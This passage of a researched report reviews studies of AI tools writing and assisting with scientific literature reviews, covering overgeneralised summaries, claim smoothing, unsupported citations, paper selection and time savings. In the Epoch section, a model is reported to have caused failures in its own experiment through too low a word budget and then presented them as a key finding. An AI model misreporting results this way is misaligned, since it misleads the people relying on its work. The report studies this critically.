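The experts also found clear scientific mistakes. One text described a warm conveyor belt, which is a stream of rising warm air, as bringing cooler air. None of the three texts mentioned that Spain lies on the path of air travelling from Africa, which is central to the debate about where the plume originates. Both of NotebookLM's direct quotations were faulty. One had the wrong page number, and the other was attributed to a 2024 article but came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

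#### Choosing what to cite

Claude Code cited more articles than Codex but didn't select them better. It cited all 18 substantial articles, but also 61 of the 84 that mention the plume in passing, so its readers would have had little help finding the important ones. Codex cited only 27 articles in total and missed five of the 18. All five were among the 14 that use the plume as part of a broader argument, and four appeared in 2020 or later, so Codex's readers would have missed some recent work.

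The tools did better at proposing research. Schultz's review had recommended, among other things, returning to the original definition, calculating where the air comes from and studying plumes that produce no storms. Codex and Claude Code both proposed versions of these ideas, but NotebookLM only repeated gaps that authors had already named. This is some evidence that Codex and Claude Code could identify gaps in a body of research. But Schultz's review had been available for more than a year, and the models' training data may have included it.

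#### Full drafts of a medical review

Sollini and colleagues also found that chatbots' drafts had thin content but language correct enough that it could mislead a reader who didn't know the subject. They gave each chatbot the 18 studies, together with the human team's tables and figures, and asked it to write the complete article. Five reviewers, deciding by majority vote, rated some titles appropriate but no other section of any draft. DeepSeek's main text was 487 words long, compared with 4,252 in the published review, and only Claude produced a reference list. The drafts often left out items that reporting standards require, such as the search method.

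The scoring explains part of this result. A section counted as appropriate if at least 70% of it matched the published review, so a good discussion that made different points could have failed. The scoring doesn't explain why an article was only 487 words long, but all the chatbots were versions from early 2025, and today's tools can write at length. Claude Code, for example, wrote 7,480 words.

### What the instructions asked for

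Al Kalbani and colleagues admit that their prompt probably discouraged insight. The tools had to cite a source and page for every claim, use no outside knowledge, and write "Not established by the provided sources" where they lacked evidence. They also had to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. Only the last label left room for synthesis, and the prompt didn't define it. None of the rules rewarded a well-argued interpretation, so a cautious human assistant with the same instructions might also have written a dull summary.

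The prompt also helped the tools, because four of the ten themes came from problems that the human review had identified, such as the ambiguity of the term and the weak evidence about the plume's origin. Identifying interesting questions is a large part of an expert's contribution, and the tools didn't have to do it for these four themes. The test may therefore have made the tools look worse at synthesis than they would with a better prompt, while making it easier for them to find the right topics.

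Sollini and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach, using short, generic prompts to see what a medical team with no special training would get. They acknowledge that better prompts would probably have improved the results. Neither team tried a second wording for the writing task, so their results don't show how much of the missing insight a user could recover by asking for it.

A careful prompt sometimes isn't enough to get a good review, because some limits are built into the tools. In *AI literature review systems*, Moulaison-Sandy, Castaño-Muñoz and colleagues tested four commercial tools on research about reading from screens. Researchers who publish in English and those who publish in Spanish often use different terms for the same ideas and don't cite each other, so a good review has to connect two separate literatures. The team asked each tool for 500 to 1,000 words, and only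 Scite and OpenRead produced more than 500. None of the four let the user restrict the sources to peer-reviewed work. The study dates from May 2025 and covers a single topic.

### Newer models and the key findings

None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent expert grading comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. These tasks aren't literature reviews, but some require similar judgement, because the model has to decide which results matter and explain them in a short report.

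*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Each model received roughly the same background as a new employee and had one attempt, with no human help. Epoch's researchers scored the work against the standards they apply to colleagues. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. They stress that this doesn't mean 65% of the work was done, since a manager would have rejected or sent back every task.

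GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their word budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. It didn't check whether its most striking result might be an artefact. This failure is especially relevant to literature reviews because a reviewer has to make the same check on every surprising study.

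In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models still had trouble picking out the key findings. They also reused existing ideas and tended to stick with their first attempt.

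If the two rounds are comparable, the scores suggest that at least one company's models are improving quickly on this kind of work. They also suggest that standard benchmarks are a poor guide to performance on it. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which adds to the doubts about the small gaps that LLM judges report between AI and human surveys.

### How far experts agree

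Experts often disagree about quality, even when they grade the same text with the same criteria. Schultz and Anderson-Frey each gave 150 scores in the Spanish plume study, and they chose the same number only 24% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if both had picked at random from the five options. Schultz's scores averaged 0.94 points higher, which explains some of the mismatch, but they also ranked the three tools differently. Schultz put Claude Code well ahead and Codex last, while Anderson-Frey put Codex slightly ahead and saw little difference among the three.

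Taste seems to account for some of this. The study describes Codex's prose as so stilted that it weakened the text even where the content was right. Schultz gave Codex his lowest score for writing quality, while Anderson-Frey gave it her highest. Schultz was also grading texts about a subject on which he had published his own conclusions. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge both problems and base their conclusions on what the two experts agreed about, such as the exaggerated consensus. Specific errors like that are more reliable evidence than the scores, because another meteorologist can check them.

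Chance variation in the tools' output adds to the uncertainty, because each tool in the Spanish plume study did each task only once. Sollini and colleagues ran the same version of Claude twice, two months apart, on the same data extraction task. It got 92% of the entries right the first time and 82% the second. The first score was the best of any chatbot, while the second would have placed Claude third. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two syntheses could easily disappear if the tools wrote them again.

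The experts in the Spanish plume study also graded three texts, none written by a human. Without a human-written text for comparison, Anderson-Frey's average of 2.8 out of 5 is hard to interpret, because she might have given a typical published review 3.2, or 4.5. Both experts knew that AI tools had written all the texts, and Schultz called them "glorified autocomplete tools" in one comment. Sikander and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing human and AI texts, but they tested only short introductions.

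Researchers could combine the strengths of these designs by having several experts grade full-length human and AI reviews of the same topic, with the authorship hidden and the lengths similar. This would take a lot of the experts' time. In the cardiology study, three experts each rated 342 individual articles, pooled from the search tools and the human reviews, without knowing where each article came from. That took more than 1,000 ratings, and each would have taken longer if the experts had been reading fifty-page surveys.

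## Experiments that isolate one kind of error

An expert who gives an AI-written review a low grade may be reacting to several faults at once, so it is hard to tell how common each fault is or what would prevent it. Other researchers have given models one narrow task, such as summarising an abstract or correcting a paragraph, and compared the result with the original text. Few of these experiments involve whole reviews, but writing a review involves repeating the same small tasks hundreds of times.

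### Claims broader than the study

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether LLMs keep the limits that scientists place on their findings. Ten models wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. A conclusion counted as generalised if it used the present tense, described a whole category without a quantity ("children like sweets") or recommended an action.

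One of the abstracts concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without an effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a Meta model, wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. Changing "was" to "is" turns the result of one trial into a general fact about the drug. The summary also omits the doses, the comparison with placebo, the 26 weeks and the result for body mass index, and it calls the drug safe, which the original conclusion doesn't. A doctor who read only the summary might expect the benefit to last for years, but the conclusion covers only 26 weeks.

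Of the 100 medical abstracts in the test, 20 had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many of the models' summaries did.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
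| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Newer models were often worse than older ones, and telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made every one tested worse except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that companies train models on the preferences of human raters, who may favour confident, widely applicable answers over cautious ones.

People did much better on the same task. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the LLM summaries with summaries by experts from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries as in the expert ones. The difference in frequency is smaller than this odds ratio suggests. If 30% of the expert summaries contained generalised conclusions, about 68% of the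 LLM summaries would, a little over twice as many.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broadly the summaries were worded and didn't assess whether the broader claims were true. Medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, whereas 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals already had generalised conclusions. The number was the same in GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries of them. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from models ignoring a medical convention, but that convention keeps a result tied to the people in the trial. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that lay readers, scientists and LLMs interpret such general sentences differently, and that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the scientists behind them would accept.

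Newer models seem to be reliable when they answer questions about one paper at a time. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a test on cancer research papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 75 questions without inventing or distorting anything. With only 75 answers each, their true error rates could be as high as about 4%. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven such errors, mostly by misreading specialised methods, and some of these errors changed its assessment of how strong the evidence was.

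### Smoothing over disagreement between papers

AI systems can also overstate findings when they combine papers. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support in the cited sources but is stronger or broader than those sources justify as a whole. An ordinary citation check misses this because at least one source supports the claim.

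Their program extracts the main conclusions from a report. One agent searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The program groups this evidence by topic, and an LLM judge scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The table gives the results for seven systems on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions.

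| System | Conclusions materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

One report overstated its conclusion about how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing old skills. It recommended protecting the important parts of the network only loosely, "not permanently frozen", although some of its own sources showed that freezing them works. Other reports concluded that combining several techniques that each save computing time would also save time, which none of the sources had tested. Smoothing was also more pronounced when the question asked which of two approaches was more promising. Such a question presupposes that one is better, and the model tends to drop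 qualifications that would make the answer less clear.

The exact percentages are uncertain, because a human annotator who scored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement. The differences between systems are more trustworthy, since a judge that was merely too strict would be unlikely to put Gemini at 93% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 27%. Gemini also wrote the longest reports and cited two to five times as many documents as the GPT-5.6 models, so it had more to reconcile. The study shows that 2026 systems still overstate, as the experts in the Spanish plume study also found when they read claims of consensus. It doesn't show that these systems overstate more than people do, because the team didn't score any human-written reviews.

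### Citations that don't support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A list of references helps answer only the first question.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often the sources LLMs cite fail to support their medical answers. Their program, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into separate statements and has an LLM compare each one with the sources cited for it. Across 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, 50% to 90% of the models' responses lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements. The checker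 was fairly accurate, since GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time in a 2024 preprint on the same method, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*

The failure rate for whole responses is so high partly because a single unsupported statement fails the whole response. If sources supported 95% of statements and errors were independent, a ten-statement response would be fully supported only about 60% of the time.

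Other audits have found similar problems in search tools and research agents. DeepTRACE, an audit led by a Salesforce researcher, tested such systems with 303 queries. According to *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, between a quarter and nearly half of the claims made in search mode were unsupported, as were 97.5% of those made in one deep-research configuration. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that a citation can link to a working page on the right topic and still fail a factual check.

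Newer systems can do much better. SurveyWeave had a support rate of 97.6%, although its surveys cover AI papers and aren't directly comparable with medical answers. The best evidence on how programs compare with humans is the OpenScholar study, in which the program's citations were about as accurate as the experts'.

#### Why citing is separate from reading

A model can give a correct citation without having used the source. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a drug interaction, and the chatbot generates the answer from its training, then attaches a document that happens to agree. The citation would pass SourceCheckup's test, but the same process would not correct the answer when the model's recall is wrong.

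To find out what triggers a citation, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and ran each question twice: once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. They then copied the activity of one internal component from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

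$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{irrelevant}}}{P_{\text{relevant}} - P_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Here $P$ is the strength of that preference. Suppose $P$ is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component into the second run raises $P$ from −2 to 1, the score is 3/6, which means the component restores half of the effect.

No single component controlled citing, but names that appeared in both the question and the document had a strong influence. If the document mentioned Uganda, the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question changed, and copying that representation was enough to restore or remove the citation. The representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the components that favour citing recovered over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were right. Van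 Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering, driven by shallow cues.

In a literature review, a process like this could attach a paper about the cost of text-message reminders to a claim about their effectiveness, because both mention reminders. But the experiment covers only one small model from 2024, and larger models may work differently. It also covers mostly one-fact answers. On harder questions that required several documents, the model cited poorly to begin with, giving exactly the right set in only 0.1% of cases.

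Singha Roy and colleagues, however, checked the logs of current models and found that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. In about two thirds of their reports, the models opened none of the pages they cited. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which is shorter than many abstracts. A person who wrote a review this way would probably miss the limitations that authors describe near the end of their papers.

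### Retracted papers

A retracted paper can pass a check for support because it exists and may state exactly what the review claims. But it fails on the third question, whether the source is good enough to rely on. A model may cite such a paper because it learned the findings before the journal retracted them, or because it retrieved an old copy without the retraction notice.

None of the experiments above measures how often assistants use retracted work without a warning, so they don't show whether newer models have improved. A separate check can help, because retractions are public and can be looked up without judging the paper. Nature (2026) describes Veracity, a tool from the company Grounded AI that compares citations with scholarly databases and the web and flags any that are invalid, are irrelevant or refer to retracted work. But if a retracted paper shaped the argument of a whole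 section, deleting the reference leaves that argument in place.

### Which papers models prefer

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten LLMs without search tools for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Of the references he could confirm as real, 77% to 92% were free to read, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 55% of all published research. The median reference had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, while the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100.

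The preference was stronger in the newer of two OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini's references had a median of 1,036 citations and 92% were free to read, compared with 743 and 78% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references, and 11% of them failed Naser's check, down from 45%. One plausible reason is that it named only papers it had memorized well, which are usually famous. Anthropic's small models changed in the opposite direction. From Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, the median fell from 743 citations to 362, and the share of references that failed the check rose from 49% to 57%.

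Naser asked for references that were either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational", which exaggerates the preference for famous papers. A careful librarian would also have answered with highly cited work. The wording of the prompts explains less of why so many of the papers were free to read, although famous papers may be more likely to have a free copy.

Human authors favour well-known papers too, so it is fairer to compare LLMs' references with the ones people choose. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises large experiments by Algaba and colleagues that did this. When generating reference lists, LLMs strongly favoured papers that were highly cited, recent, short-titled and from prestigious venues, amplifying biases that human authors already have. Biases by gender, ethnicity and country were weaker than in human citations, and the models may have corrected them slightly.

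A search tool changes the cause of the bias, because the model then depends on which articles it can open. When Al Kalbani and colleagues ran the Spanish plume searches without a library login, both coding agents did much better on recent work than on older work. Codex's share rose from 28% for articles published before 2000 to 59% for those from 2020 or later, and Claude Code's rose from 6% to 33%. With the login, this gap closed for Codex but not for Claude Code.

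### The same model, opposite reviews

Choosing different papers can change a review's whole argument. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) collected 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable. Two researchers and Anthropic's Claude rated each paper's importance. The researchers then agreed on the 31 papers they considered most relevant. Only six of these were also in Claude's top 31, compared with about 3.4 expected if Claude had picked at random (31 × 31 / 280).

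The team next had Claude write a review from each list, using the same prompt. The review from Claude's own list was politically neutral and built around the field's mainstream theory, in which innovations start in small niches and spread. The review from the researchers' list, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, was critical and post-colonial and paid close attention to power, though the team hadn't asked for either orientation.

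A review should reflect its sources, so different papers can reasonably lead to different texts. The danger is that each text read like a balanced account of the field, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the other was possible. Claude also left eleven of the assigned papers out of the second review, so the researchers' choice of papers didn't fully determine what the review covered.

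Human selection is unstable too. The two researchers' ratings of the 280 papers agreed with a kappa of only 0.31, well below what people usually reach with detailed criteria. One researcher's agreement with Claude was 0.17, and the other's agreement with ChatGPT was −0.01, no better than chance. A second human team might therefore have chosen a different 31 papers and written a third kind of review. At this stage, Lahlou and colleagues also wrote only one review from each list, without rerunning the prompt to see how much the orientation varies when the papers stay the same, and they judged the results themselves. The experiment is an example of sensitivity to selection, but it doesn't measure how often selection changes a review's conclusions.

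### Corrections that change the meaning

Many authors write a text themselves and use an LLM only to correct the language. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is safe, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after receiving expert feedback, which provides a human baseline. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to grammar corrections only.

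One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The corrected sentence contradicts itself, because it reverses the comparison but keeps the conclusion that America isn't ready. It also omits "perhaps". In a literature review, deleting a word like that could turn a tentative finding into a firm one, and an author skimming the corrected text might not notice.

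The team converted each version of the essays into an embedding and measured how far it moved. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. Under that instruction, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns.

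Embeddings respond to style as well as meaning, so these distances don't show how many essays' arguments changed, and one reversed sentence doesn't show how often reversals happen. The feedback sometimes recommended changes to content, which may also have encouraged the models to go beyond grammar. But the feedback can't be the whole explanation, because emotional language shifted even more when the models worked without it. All three models were small and cheap, and student essays are less technical than reviews. Authors therefore have good reason to compare the two versions line by line, but the study doesn't estimate how often a stronger model would distort a scientific paragraph.

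In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on GPT-4o-mini were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than those without an LLM. People who used it only to look things up or get advice wrote essays much like those of people without an LLM.

### What prompts and checks can fix

Better instructions work well against overstatement if the model also has the full text. Singha Roy and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They wrote instructions on matching the strength of a claim to the evidence, and in some runs they supplied the full text of the documents the model had originally cited. The table shows the share of conclusions that were still materially overstated.

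| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions probably work better with the documents because a model can't report a limitation that it hasn't been given. The improved reports were longer than the originals, so the models weren't just avoiding conclusions. These results are more encouraging than those of Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, in which a prompt that only told models to avoid inaccuracies backfired. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 in that experiment did cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. However, ordinary chat interfaces often don't let users change this setting.

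Asking a model to revise its work without new material improves it very little. When the same team had Sonnet 5 revise its reports this way, their average score on an expert-written rubric rose by 1.1 points from 64.4. The score rose by 9.7 points when the model received the cited documents, and by 12.0 when it received the supporting and conflicting evidence that the team's program had collected.

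Automatic checkers can verify an answer one claim at a time. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* found that this improved small models more than large ones, and that a simpler round of self-correction worked about as well for the large models. But a checker may be prone to the same errors it is supposed to catch. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test on policy summaries of scientific papers, leading models often rated overstated or partly supported claims as fully supported. They seem to be better at detecting that a source is about something else than at detecting that a claim has dropped a qualifier such as "in this sample".

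Selection is harder to correct with a prompt. Lahlou and colleagues found that prompting could fix most of the problems they saw, but only because they knew the field well enough to notice them, and prompting couldn't alert them to relevant papers they had never come across. Some checks may make selection worse. Naser suggests keeping only the references that at least three models give independently. About 96% of these were real, compared with 17% of the references that only one model gave. Papers that several models give are likely to be famous, so this filter would leave a reviewer with fewer invented references but probably a stronger bias towards well-known work.

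## Trials, pilots and surveys of people who use AI for reviews

Most of the experiments described so far tested AI systems working alone. In practice, a researcher usually chooses the tool, then reads and corrects its output before anyone else sees the review. A review team mainly needs to know whether the tool improves its work, or saves time without making the work worse. Researchers have timed people on single tasks fairly often, but they have rarely compared whole reviews done with and without AI.

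### A UK comparison of two reviews

One of the few comparisons of whole reviews comes from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a UK government unit. In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), two junior BIT researchers separately reviewed how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. They worked from January to March 2024, in partnership with two government departments. Both had been at BIT for about two years and had produced reviews before. They received the same briefing, search terms, inclusion criteria and writing template.

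One researcher worked without AI. The other found papers with Elicit and the similar tool Consensus, screened and summarised them with Claude 2, and used Claude 2 and GPT-4 to help with the writing.

| Phase | Human only (hours) | With AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing papers | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
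| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted review took 23% less time than the human one. Before revisions it had taken 36 hours (36%) less, but its draft then needed almost nine more hours of revision. The departments had judged the human draft to be stronger. Reviewers said the AI-assisted draft tended to present each insight in isolation, whereas the human researcher had shown how the studies' conclusions related to each other. Two years later, the experts who graded the Spanish plume syntheses made much the same complaint about much newer models.

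Selection also took longer with AI. Egan and colleagues attribute this to the researcher working without AI having engaged more deeply with the papers while scanning. But the AI-assisted researcher spent four hours of the scanning phase choosing tools, and wouldn't need to repeat all of that for a second review.

Egan and colleagues considered the finished reviews similar in quality. Each review identified six ways in which new technology affects growth and productivity, and the researchers counted four of the six as similar in theme. Some of these matches are loose. On costs, the human review says that larger firms can better absorb the high price of new technology, while the AI-assisted review says that new technology lowers costs and barriers to entry, particularly for smaller firms. A policymaker might conclude from the first that small firms need help to adopt technology, and from the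 second that the technology itself helps them.

The two reviews shared only four references, out of 20 in the human review and 22 in the AI-assisted one. Half of the studies in the AI-assisted review focused on the UK, compared with a fifth in the human review, which is an advantage for the AI-assisted review given the topic. The AI-assisted review cited eight studies from 2000 to 2009, one from 2010 to 2017 and 13 from later years, a pattern like the "missing middle" that Poe and Dryer described. The topic may partly explain this gap, because the human review also cited only three studies from 2010 to 2017.

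Each group had only one researcher, so nobody can separate the effect of the tools from the differences between two people. One may work faster than the other, and Lahlou's team found that two people can choose very different papers even without AI. The reviewers also knew which text was AI-assisted, and several said this affected how they read it. Egan and colleagues call the exercise effectively a case study and suggest repeating it on more topics, or giving both researchers the same fixed set of papers.

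### Timing single tasks

Screening and data extraction are easier to time than a whole review. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial, in which each participant worked both with and without an LLM. Extracting data from papers on emerging infectious diseases took an average of 27.5 minutes with the LLM and 34.5 minutes without it. The trial's estimate of the saving was 7.9 minutes, or about 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a saving of 17.3, so the LLM may not have saved any time.

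In the trial, all 9 extractions made with the LLM and all 11 made without it were accurate. That is too few extractions to show that the LLM is safe to use. Someone who got a quarter of extractions wrong would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of getting all nine right.

Developers found larger benefits in two tests of their own tools. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025), two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trials with and without suggestions from LEADS, a model trained for this work. The suggestions raised accuracy from 80% to 85% and cut the time per item from 114 to 83 seconds. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (2025), two people picked the ten most relevant studies from 100 candidates. They worked 44% faster and found more of the relevant studies when a program called TrialMind had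 ranked the candidates first. But in a real systematic review, the number of eligible studies is unknown, and a reviewer can't stop at ten.

Some reports of time saved count only the model's time. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (2025), the model took 26.6 seconds per study. With human review included, extraction took just under 14 minutes, about 22 minutes less than extraction by a person. The model alone was about 80 times as fast as manual work, but the whole process was only about 2.6 times as fast. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that extraction took 3.5 hours with ChatGPT and 25 to 30 hours with human raters. This comparison is fair only if people would accept ChatGPT's output without checking it.

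Data extracted with AI can need a lot of correction. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), a case study in health economics, AI-assisted extraction was 73% accurate on average, and every study had at least one error. A quarter of the entries on costs were wrong, and costs are often what health economists most want to know. With an error rate like this, a reviewer has to go back to every paper, which is the step that takes the most time in manual extraction.

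Researchers who test LLMs on review tasks are more often positive than negative about them. Lieberum and colleagues (2025) classified the verdicts of 37 studies as promising (54%), neutral (24%) or not promising (22%). A count like this gives a test with two participants the same weight as a large trial, and it doesn't measure how much time anyone saved. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that studies reported good performance but rarely described safeguards that a reader could verify.

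Developers' involvement in testing has also led to a retraction at Cochrane. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it*, a Cochrane journal invited the company Nested Knowledge in January 2025 to submit a paper on its review tool, AutoLit. The authors disclosed their affiliations and their shares in the company. The journal published the paper in October and retracted it a few months later over conflicts of interest.

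### Background questions in US government reviews

AI may be more useful for parts of a review that don't require a systematic search. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality commissions systematic reviews that also answer contextual questions about the background to the main findings, such as how compression of the spinal cord in the neck develops without treatment. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026) took one such question from each of 25 reviews and put it to ChatGPT, Bard, Claude or Perplexity, using versions from about 2023. Two raters compared the AI answers with the human reviewers' answers.

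The raters gave the LLM answers an average of 4.48 out of 5 for structure but only 2.86 for how well they matched the human answers. Five of the 25 answers got the lowest possible score for matching, but four of those scored at least 4 for structure. The LLMs tended to provide general background, while the human reviewers answered the specific question with more nuance. Only Perplexity could provide citations, and one answer cited three publications that neither the raters nor a librarian could find.

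An answer can differ from the human review and still be correct. One answer about weight gain in pregnancy mentioned a higher risk of neural tube defects, which the human review had left out, and one of the raters confirmed the point in other sources. The raters found few factual errors overall but often disagreed about whether an answer was useful. One called the answer about care for adult survivors of childhood cancer "quite helpful", and the other called it very unclear.

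The LLMs answered within seconds, but checking an answer took the raters between 10 minutes and an hour. Hempel and colleagues didn't measure how long people take to write such answers, so the study can't show whether the LLMs saved time. The researchers suggest using the answers as first drafts or as a source of ideas. Answers from current tools that link to their sources would probably be quicker to check than those from the 2023 versions, most of which gave readers nothing to look up.

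### Why Cochrane found the tools slower

Cochrane has reached a much less favourable conclusion from its own pilots of tools for screening and data extraction. Its editor-in-chief writes in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* (May 2026) that so far "the whole process takes longer than doing the work manually". Both the tool and the person using it need a long period of training before the results are reliable.

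This seems to contradict the time savings above, but the two sides mostly measure different things. In *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on AI and productivity, Lijo (2026) distinguishes a "stopwatch view" of time saved, which counts only what a clock records during the task, from a "ledger view", which compares the complete workflow with and without the tool, each continued until someone uses the result. Lijo points out that some apparent savings only move the work, for example from writing to reading, or from the author to whoever later finds a mistake.

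The timed extraction tests generally leave out the time a team spends choosing a tool, learning it and testing whether it works for the review at hand. The UK comparison includes the choice of tools and the revisions, and its saving fell from 36% to 23% once revisions were counted. Cochrane's editor-in-chief is describing the whole process, including the training.

A simple calculation shows how a tool can speed up every extraction and still slow down the review. If setting up the tool takes $F$ hours, and each study takes $t_m$ hours by hand and $t_a$ hours with AI, including checking, the team breaks even at

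$$n = \frac{F}{t_m - t_a}$$

studies. Suppose that the tool saves 22 minutes per study, as the customised ChatGPT did, and that learning and testing it takes 20 hours. The team then breaks even at about 55 studies. The average test review in MetaSyn had 19.5 eligible studies. With 20 studies, the tool would save a little over seven hours, and the team would finish almost 13 hours later than if it had worked by hand.

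The 20 hours are only an assumption, but the calculation suggests that AI is more likely to save time overall in screening, where even a small saving on each of thousands of abstracts can make up for a long setup. Saving ten seconds on each of 10,000 abstracts frees nearly 28 hours. The calculation also helps explain the extreme speeds that developers report, such as the two days in which otto-SR updated 12 Cochrane reviews. Its developers had already spent the time needed to build and tune the program.

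Cochrane's standards probably add to the difference. A team that would otherwise accept one person's unchecked extraction risks little by using a model, but Cochrane recommends that two people extract data independently, and it must be able to defend each decision. Cochrane's account also comes from a single organisation's pilots and lacks the hours for each stage that Egan and colleagues recorded. It is good evidence that existing tools can slow down careful reviewers, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

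### One checked database for many reviews

As a remedy, the editor-in-chief proposes using AI to build shared databases of studies, which people would then verify, instead of using it to produce individual reviews. For example, one group may be reviewing malaria treatments for children while another reviews treatments for adults. At present, each group screens studies and extracts data separately. With a verified database of all studies of malaria treatments, both groups could start from the same records. The editor-in-chief expects this to save days of work on the average review.

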